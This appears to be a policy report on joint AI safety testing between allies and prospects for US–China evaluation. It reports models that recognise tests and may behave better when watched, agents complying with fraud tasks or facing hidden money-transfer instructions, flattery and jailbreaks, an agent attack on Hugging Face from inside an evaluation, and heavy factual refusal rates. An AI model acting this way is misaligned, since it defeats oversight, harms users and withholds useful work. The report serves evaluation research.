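Both institutes also belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among the founders. The network planned joint testing exercises from the start, and has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

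Shortly before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched, American, British and Singaporean teams tried joint testing on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They chose easy public tests because they wanted to learn about the process and expected the model to do well. They met every week and recorded each choice. The scores below come from the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

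| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, first results | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School maths, after the teams compared code | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

Singapore's first maths score was more than six points below the American one, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to how their programs extracted the final answer and to limits on how much the model could write. For example, a program that checks for "18" might mark "$18.00" as wrong, and a tight limit can cut the model off before it reaches its answer.

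In reading comprehension, the American team's score was more than nine points above the British team's, though no team had made a mistake. The gap arose because the American team spent extra time refining its instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. This points to a risk for any US–China exercise, because a government that wanted its own model to look harmless could get a low score by putting little effort into the test.

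The American team also ran a general knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had written its worked examples only in English. Network members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests. A second exercise then tested how well models obey safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with help from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

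### Which settings change a score

The network's third exercise moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the first results to a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. British, EU and Australian testers ran two open models on Cybench and Intercode, an easier set of 79 hacking tasks. They then changed one setting at a time to find out which settings affected the results.

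| Setting | What the testers changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | Cybench or Intercode | The largest of all |
| Prompt | Extra instructions about how to reason | Not significant |
| Tools | Took away Python or the command-line tools | Not significant |
| Temperature, which controls how random the answers are | Several values from 0.55 to 1.15 | High values hurt one model and not the other |
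| Length | Doubled the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens | Almost none |
| Attempts | Up to ten at each task | The estimate became steadier up to about five attempts, then stopped improving |

The result for prompts is surprising given the pilot's results. The difference may be that the American team in the pilot had tailored its instructions to the reading test, whereas the hacking agents received only general advice about reasoning. Taking away a tool may have mattered little because Python and the command line can do many of the same jobs. But two models aren't enough to establish a general rule. American and Chinese teams would have to repeat these checks for each new test, which would be tedious but would involve nothing secret.

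Teams can also report the same attempts in different ways. One of the two models solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. A team that counts every task solved at least once would give the model full credit for all 45, while a team that averages over all attempts would give it only partial credit and could report a far lower score. The American testers of o1 reported both figures for Cybench, 45% for tasks solved at least once and 35% for the average.

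### A difference of 10 points

Take two teams that each give a model 100 tasks, with no task in common. One reports a success rate of 50% and the other 60%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.07

or 7 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 14 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from −4 to +24 points. The two scores don't differ reliably. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, each team would need about 390 tasks. Four attempts at each of the original 100 would be a poor substitute, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

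The teams could learn more from 100 tasks if both used the same ones, because they could then look only at the tasks where their results differed.

| | Tasks only the first team's model solved | Tasks only the second team's model solved | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teams mostly agree | 2 | 12 | 10 points | About 7 points |
| The teams often disagree | 20 | 30 | 10 points | About 14 points |

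In the top row, the second team's set-up probably gets more out of the model, and the teams should look for the reason. In the bottom row, chance could explain the gap. A shared set of tasks therefore makes a small exercise much more informative, but it requires each country to show the other its questions.

The margin of error accounts only for chance. Singapore's faulty maths score came from the same questions as the American score, and a test ten times as long would have narrowed the margin without removing the fault. The teams found the fault because they could read each other's code and transcripts.

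### Grading in nine languages

Singapore led the other half of the third exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of private information. The tasks included harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport, and harmless requests containing a trap, such as reading a file with a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. Testers gave two agents 156 of these tasks in each of nine languages, including English and Mandarin, and ran each task once. The larger agent behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in about 23%.

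These figures depend heavily on who did the grading. Two other AI models acted as judges, and human graders checked every case. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In one case, an agent began a harmful task and paused to ask a question. The human graders counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

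In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the human graders. If an American and a Chinese team relied on judges like these, they could underestimate a model's danger in most languages and overestimate it in Mandarin. Human graders who read Mandarin would have to check at least a sample of the results.

The human graders didn't always agree on whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, or whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some graders forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others more often marked cases as impossible to judge. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test. American and Chinese experts would probably disagree on more cases, since their countries' laws on privacy and blocked websites differ.

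Translation caused failures unrelated to safety. A translator might change a person's name in the task but leave the old one in the simulated tool, so the agent would search for someone who didn't exist. The teams reviewed the translations by hand but couldn't test every function.

### Models that recognise tests

Some agents identified the test as a simulation. In one fraud task, the tester told an agent to create a fake identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. The agent did so, described the task as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. In English alone, Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases for the larger model and five for the smaller one. These cases don't show whether the agent would have refused a request it believed was real.

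Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 also suggests that models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. Casper and Mindermann list this among the unsolved problems of evaluation, and DeepSeek's model often appeared to recognise Fangcun's shutdown tests. A model may behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, or do something harmful because it assumes that nobody will get hurt, so tests can understate or overstate how dangerous it is.

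In a joint exercise, agreement between the teams is weaker evidence than it looks, because American and Chinese testers who use the same unconvincing simulation may get matching scores that are both wrong. Seah and colleagues suggest making simulated tools behave like real ones. In their exercise, agents tried to use GitHub's normal search commands on an imitation that didn't accept them. Having each team build its own simulation of the same situation would also help, because a large gap between their results would be a warning sign.

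### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

The closest existing case of reciprocal testing involved two American companies. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house behaviour and safeguard tests on each other's public models without sharing any weights.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a version of Claude to play the user in thousands of simulated conversations. Claude also scored the conversations, without being told which model it was grading. OpenAI's o3 generally behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks. All the models except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

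OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. The refusals kept them from making things up but made them less useful.

Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. Bowman and colleagues left out o3-pro because their tools didn't work with its interface, and they couldn't run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI wrote some of its attacks while probing its own models and replayed them on Claude, so it could have missed weaknesses that only Claude has. Its automatic grader also made mistakes, which made Claude look worse than o3 on one set of jailbreaks until OpenAI corrected for them.

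Still, the exercise is an encouraging sign that rivals are willing to report fairly on each other. Anthropic published results in which a competitor's model did better than its own, and the companies exchanged findings before publication to avoid misunderstandings. But each company knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, so both had a reason to be careful.

The companies later discussed a more formal arrangement, which The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed in September 2026. Each would again have had access to the other's models through an interface, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The agreement would have been legally binding but, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, would not have covered unreleased models.

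It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic ever signed the cross-testing agreement. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* places the talks early in the year and cites a source who didn't know whether the companies had finished before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the negotiations as still under way in late September.

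Competition law is one possible obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that cooperation between leading developers could break antitrust rules, and on 20 September paying subscribers sued over the companies' talk of slowing AI development together, SBS reports. By then, OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust exemption, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*.

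OpenAI is giving independent testers far more access than it offered Anthropic. Since the Hugging Face attack, it has announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, the testers may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and Apollo will examine some unreleased models. If two companies in the same country limit each other to products already on sale, an American company is unlikely to let a Chinese competitor see more.

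### Whether Chinese testers or models took part

No Chinese institution appears among the testers in any of these exercises. All the models that the testers named in the US–UK test, the network's pilot and the companies' exchange were American.

The network's third exercise is harder to judge because Seah and colleagues withheld the models' names. The smaller agent in the fraud tests probably wasn't Chinese, since its developer didn't claim that it supported Mandarin. The other models could have been, but even then their developers needn't have taken part. The exercises therefore provide evidence about how allied governments and American companies work together, but not about how Chinese testers would work with them.

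### What a US–China exercise could copy

The network's pilot would be the easiest to imitate. American and Chinese teams could write down their settings in advance, then each test the same open-weight model on the same public questions. They could meet weekly and review each other's code and transcripts until they could explain any difference in their results. Castro's proposed exercises could begin this way, without any company's permission.

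A joint test can also use code from a country that does not take part. The third exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench, although no American institution participated. A Chinese institute could run the same software on its own machines and send back its logs.

In February 2026 the network's members, including the US, agreed on some principles about reproducibility, transparency and the objectives of an evaluation, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). American officials could offer these principles to China as a starting point. But the members had not settled what information testers should share, and that question would be much harder to settle between rivals.

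The US–UK test of o1 would be hard to repeat with China because it depended on OpenAI's willingness to provide an unreleased model without its full safeguards. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes, which it describes as work with "allied governments", a group that doesn't include China. The British institute could also keep its biology results private without causing a dispute, whereas in a US–China test each side would wonder what the other was hiding.

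The companies' exchange depended on different protections. Each could have cut off the other's account, and under the proposed 2026 agreement a court could have punished a company that secretly kept the other's data. An American developer would struggle to enforce a promise not to keep data against a Chinese laboratory, and is unlikely to try, given the accusations of distillation. Exchanging findings before publication would be easier to adopt, because each side need only give the other time to point out errors.

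Transcripts were the most useful thing the teams in the pilot shared, but transcripts from a serious hacking test would be among the most dangerous things to share. Sharing transcripts from a school maths test doesn't carry this risk. A US–China exercise could start with something equally harmless, so that both teams could find the faults in their methods before either had to decide how much of a sensitive test to show the other.

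## Who has the authority and the skills to run the tests

In the exercises between allies, each government sent an institute whose staff test models for a living. Most proposals for US–China testing leave the choice of testers open. The testers would need the skill to run a serious test and enough authority to obtain the model, and no organisation in either country clearly has both.

### The American candidates

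The obvious American candidate is CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, and the Asia Society considers it to have more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that in late September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

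NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the centre to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. The centre can't license a model or delay a release. Its staff are also supposed to assess "adversary" systems, look for hidden backdoors in them and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. A Chinese official invited to write a common standard with CAISI would therefore have reason to be wary.

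CAISI is also small, and its leadership keeps changing. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

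In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, announced a letter in which the Republican senator asked the White House to reverse this. CAISI's findings on Kimi K3 still came out in July, but by November it had stopped publishing research, the Associated Press reports. If CAISI can't publish its own results, it is in a poor position to promise a Chinese partner a joint report.

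CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three of CAISI's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others hoped the move would bring it more money and influence. For the same reasons, Chinese testers might trust CAISI's results less but take its promises in talks more seriously.

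*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Officials must develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

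Access is voluntary, and the order rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The draft also omitted the commerce secretary from the list of officials to consult. The final order includes him, through NIST, but doesn't name CAISI.

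The administration finished the detailed testing framework by the beginning of August and has kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies don't have to publish the results or disclose whether they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. Chinese officials who asked how the United States tests models before release would therefore be requesting information that the American public doesn't have.

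Since April 2024, the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment to see whether they could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. This testing depends on Anthropic's cooperation. The Commerce Department can use export controls to keep foreign testers away from an American model, as it did with Mythos and Fable, but it can't use them to require a company to give those testers access.

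AI companies have most of the control over testing. They know their models best, and they can limit what independent evaluators see or skip independent evaluation altogether, according to the Associated Press.

Congress could change this. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

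The bill would put the authority and the skills to run the tests in one agency, the NSA. But the NSA also attacks foreign networks, so Chinese testers would probably find it the hardest agency to work with. The Asia Society doubts that the NSA should take part in the early stages of the dialogue.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes another bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. The bill would give testers little help because it covers incidents outside testing and systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began inside an evaluation and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

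### The Chinese candidates

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), requires companies that develop large foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products) to undergo security assessments. No American agency has this power. According to the Asia Society, the CAC's registration system is the main way for a generative AI service to get clearance. Because the system clears services, a model that a company keeps for internal use might never go through it.

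The CAC's main concern is what people read online. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. This fits Knight and Singer's complaint that Chinese regulators have concentrated on politically sensitive content and neglected catastrophic risks. The CAC can draw on technical bodies such as CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response team, but responding to network attacks takes different skills from testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

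The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) works on industrial policy and technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, and one of its vice-ministers has represented China at international meetings on AI safety. The army and the police and intelligence ministries know about hacking. None of them has the specific job of evaluating frontier models.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), CAISI's apparent counterpart, is a network of institutions rather than a government agency. Its founders presented it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It doesn't test models itself, but several of its members do, including Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, CAICT, the Beijing Academy of AI and Shanghai AI Lab. The Beijing academy would be an awkward partner because it is on the US Entity List, which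 restricts American exports to it.

Shanghai AI Lab is the strongest candidate on skill because it has already tested both Chinese and American models. But a "red" rating from the lab doesn't oblige anyone to stop a release. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Yi Zeng, who signed the first IDAIS statement, also has relevant expertise but no regulatory power.

| Organisation | Can it compel a developer to provide a model? | Can it run a serious test? |
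|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No | Yes, but with a small budget |
| NSA | No, unless Congress changes the law | Yes, for hacking |
| US nuclear security agency | No | Yes, for nuclear and radiological risks |
| American developers | They own the models | Yes |
| CAC | It can require an assessment before a service launches | For content; doubtful for catastrophic risks |
| MIIT and the science ministry | Neither has a specific mandate for frontier models | Not themselves; MIIT can draw on expert institutes |
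| CnAISDA | No | Not itself; several members can |
| Shanghai AI Lab | No | Yes |
| Chinese developers | They own the models | Capacity varies |

### Whether skill and authority are really separate

The Asia Society argues that in both countries the best model testers have little power, while the powerful agencies can't properly test models. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap". Mistrust would limit cooperation in any case, but the gap could explain why talks stall even when both leaders want them to succeed.

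China has an official list of the relevant dangers and a regulator that can delay a launch, but no organisation with both the job of testing for those dangers and the power to act on the results. The list is in the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 and CNCERT/CC issued in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. The framework covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it introduces a system for grading risks.

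In the United States, by contrast, the NSA has both expertise in hacking and, under the June order, the authority to decide which models are dangerously good at it, though the order combines the two only for that risk. The main problem is that no US agency, including the NSA, has the power to make companies submit to testing.

Suppose the two governments agreed to test their own companies' new models for a month before release, to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither government would be equipped to carry out the agreement. If an American developer refused, CAISI could only ask again, and the June order wouldn't help because its benchmark covers only hacking. If a Chinese developer refused, the CAC could probably withhold its approval, but it would then need someone to run the test, and Shanghai AI Lab left biological weapons out of its latest round of tests.

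Another problem is that the United States has built its main testing process around hacking, the subject it would find hardest to discuss with China. The Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subjects for technical exchange, because neither country wants such abilities to spread. It considers hacking much more sensitive, because the United States has accused China of breaking into critical infrastructure and copying American models.

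How much the gap in authority matters depends on how the joint tests are designed. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab could already download the same open-weight model and compare results without compelling anyone to cooperate. They would need authority to test an unreleased model or to delay a release after a bad result.

Weak institutions can't explain every delay. The incident channel was still not operating in mid-November, although a basic version would require little technical skill. A lack of urgency among senior officials could explain this delay just as well as a shortage of testers.

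The Asia Society expects progress to take at least one or two years, with expert bodies comparing evaluations under the supervision of security and diplomatic officials. It hopes talks will push China to concentrate its testing in a few members of CnAISDA and give them real authority. The US government may also reorganize its side. TechRadar reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to AI's risks.

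### Why the Geneva talks achieved little

According to the Asia Society, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation at the May 2024 meeting. Both specialised in technology policy, but neither came from an organisation that tests models. The foreign ministry department responsible for North America and Oceania led China's delegation. This only partly supports the common view that the meeting suffered from a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats.

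Some relevant Chinese agencies also took part. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the CAC, MIIT, the science ministry and the economic planning commission had supporting roles. The Asia Society blames both governments, arguing that they relied on generalists without technical capacity or authority over frontier models, and that the channel didn't survive the change of American president.

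The two delegations also wanted different things. Geopolitechs describes China as treating the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks. Project Syndicate reported that American officials saw the dialogue as being about threats and raised concerns only about China's use of AI. More engineers on either side wouldn't have resolved this difference, although they might have found a narrower subject to discuss.

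Later proposals would send a different mix of people.

| Proposal | Who would take part |
|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Specialists from government agencies, who would meet regularly |
| Center for American Progress | Officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations |
| Liccardo–Kiley bill | The State Department and other agencies, with CAISI gathering outside experts to develop standards |
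| Castro | Researchers, under an academic or multilateral framework |
| Asia Society | Expert testing bodies, supervised by security and diplomatic officials |
| Kimmel | Officials, who would first consult companies, scientists and safety organisations |

Kimmel wants Washington to invite public comments before it negotiates, as it did for the new US–China Board of Trade. Officials could ask which safety measures would fail without the other government, and which warning signs the latest open-weight models have shown. This would be cheap and might raise problems the delegation hadn't thought of. But a company could use the consultation to steer talks away from tests it didn't want.

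Economic officials lead the current dialogue. The Asia Society points out that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy and that Bessent's staff is small. But he has one advantage over the Americans who went to Geneva, because the June order makes the Treasury jointly responsible for the domestic testing framework. If he wanted to describe American testing to China, he could ask his own officials what they were allowed to disclose.

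He Lifeng, his Chinese counterpart, oversees finance and trade negotiations. The CAC answers to a party commission in which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a leading role. He Lifeng could therefore agree to exchange test methods without controlling the regulator that would have to take part. The foreign ministry could negotiate the wording, but it lacks technical staff and the rank to direct the other ministries. The Asia Society suggests watching whether China includes Yi Zeng in its team. With him there, someone on the Chinese side could discuss how a test works, though that wouldn't guarantee a deal.

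### What negotiators and AI experts think is possible

In a poll that Kimmel conducted at the research organisation GovAI and published in September 2026, two groups saw the prospects differently. One group was seven former officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was six people who work on AI safety or take part in Track II dialogues.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two of the twelve topics a better-than-even chance of productive talks. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

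Kimmel lists the four topics that did best on value and feasibility combined. All four are dangers or ways to control them, and none is model evaluation. The closest is biosecurity controls on models. Talks about those controls would still involve evaluation, because officials would need tests to find out which models require controls and whether the controls work. The poll therefore gives some support to starting with biological risks, but it doesn't show how either group would rate a shared test.

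The former officials had good reasons for pessimism. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended unrelated military, law-enforcement and climate talks. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military didn't connect the call. An arrangement for testing AI could fail in the same way if officials stopped answering messages, even while the protocol remained in place.

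Small differences between the groups mean little, because in a group of six, one person who changes a rating from 2 to 5 raises the average by half a point on a scale that spans only four points. The general pattern is more believable, since it held across nearly every topic and fits the two groups' experience. Former officials have watched agreements collapse, while people in unofficial dialogues have mostly met Chinese experts who chose to take part.

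### American fears of empty talks and lost technology

Sceptics in Washington worry that China would talk for years and concede nothing. Kimmel says they argue that long negotiations preserve the status quo, which in some areas is what Beijing wants. They also point to China's slow enforcement of earlier promises on trade and hacking. Shared terms can hide different aims. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting China's technology industry from foreigners as well as protecting users from accidents.

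Both the US and China have been vague. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that safeguards would be positive, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what that would involve, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

Kimmel replies that these objections don't apply equally to every subject. He would leave export controls to the economic talks and accept that the two governments will never agree about censorship. They could still discuss some risks to both countries, starting with exchanges of information that take little effort. His reply would be much weaker if American officials postponed a domestic rule because talks were under way.

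Another fear is that China would use testing to acquire American technology. The Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers have argued they can't seriously assess a model without access to it. People in Washington can easily hear this as a demand for American secrets. Serious testing does require access, which is also valuable to a competitor. Exercises on open-weight models avoid this problem, and a shared test site could reduce it for closed models.

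This disagreement doesn't follow party lines, according to Semafor. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, was open to a dialogue but wanted to see the details. Others thought it could backfire.

### Chinese fears of containment

Many in China suspect that Americans use safety as an excuse to hold their country back. Kimmel cites a commentary in Chinese state media that accuses the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. He thinks Beijing could see ambitious deals the same way, such as Plan A, a proposal that would have countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. A pause would be easier for the leading country to accept. Kimmel compares this to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building up to parity instead of negotiating while it is behind.

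American policy gives the suspicion some support. CAISI's mandate includes securing American dominance of standards, and Washington tightened its chip restrictions again in November. Gottheimer, who wants the NSA to review American models, has also introduced a bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. The Asia Society adds that American laboratories look like part of the national-security state because they cooperate closely with security agencies. That impression will seem more convincing in Beijing the more the NSA leads American testing.

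Chinese experts and officials have nevertheless asked for talks. AI Safety in China reports that Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. A month earlier in Davos, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume. Before the Beijing summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety. Such public statements are easy to issue, but they make it hard to argue that China rejects the whole subject.

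The best way to answer the fear of containment is to propose an exchange of methods, which wouldn't cap China's computing power or stop its companies from publishing their models' weights. American officials could make the offer more credible by including unflattering information about the United States, such as the briefing on the Hugging Face attack that the Center for American Progress recommended. A Chinese laboratory could use the briefing to check whether its own agents might escape from a test, and an American company would have to admit in front of a rival what went wrong.
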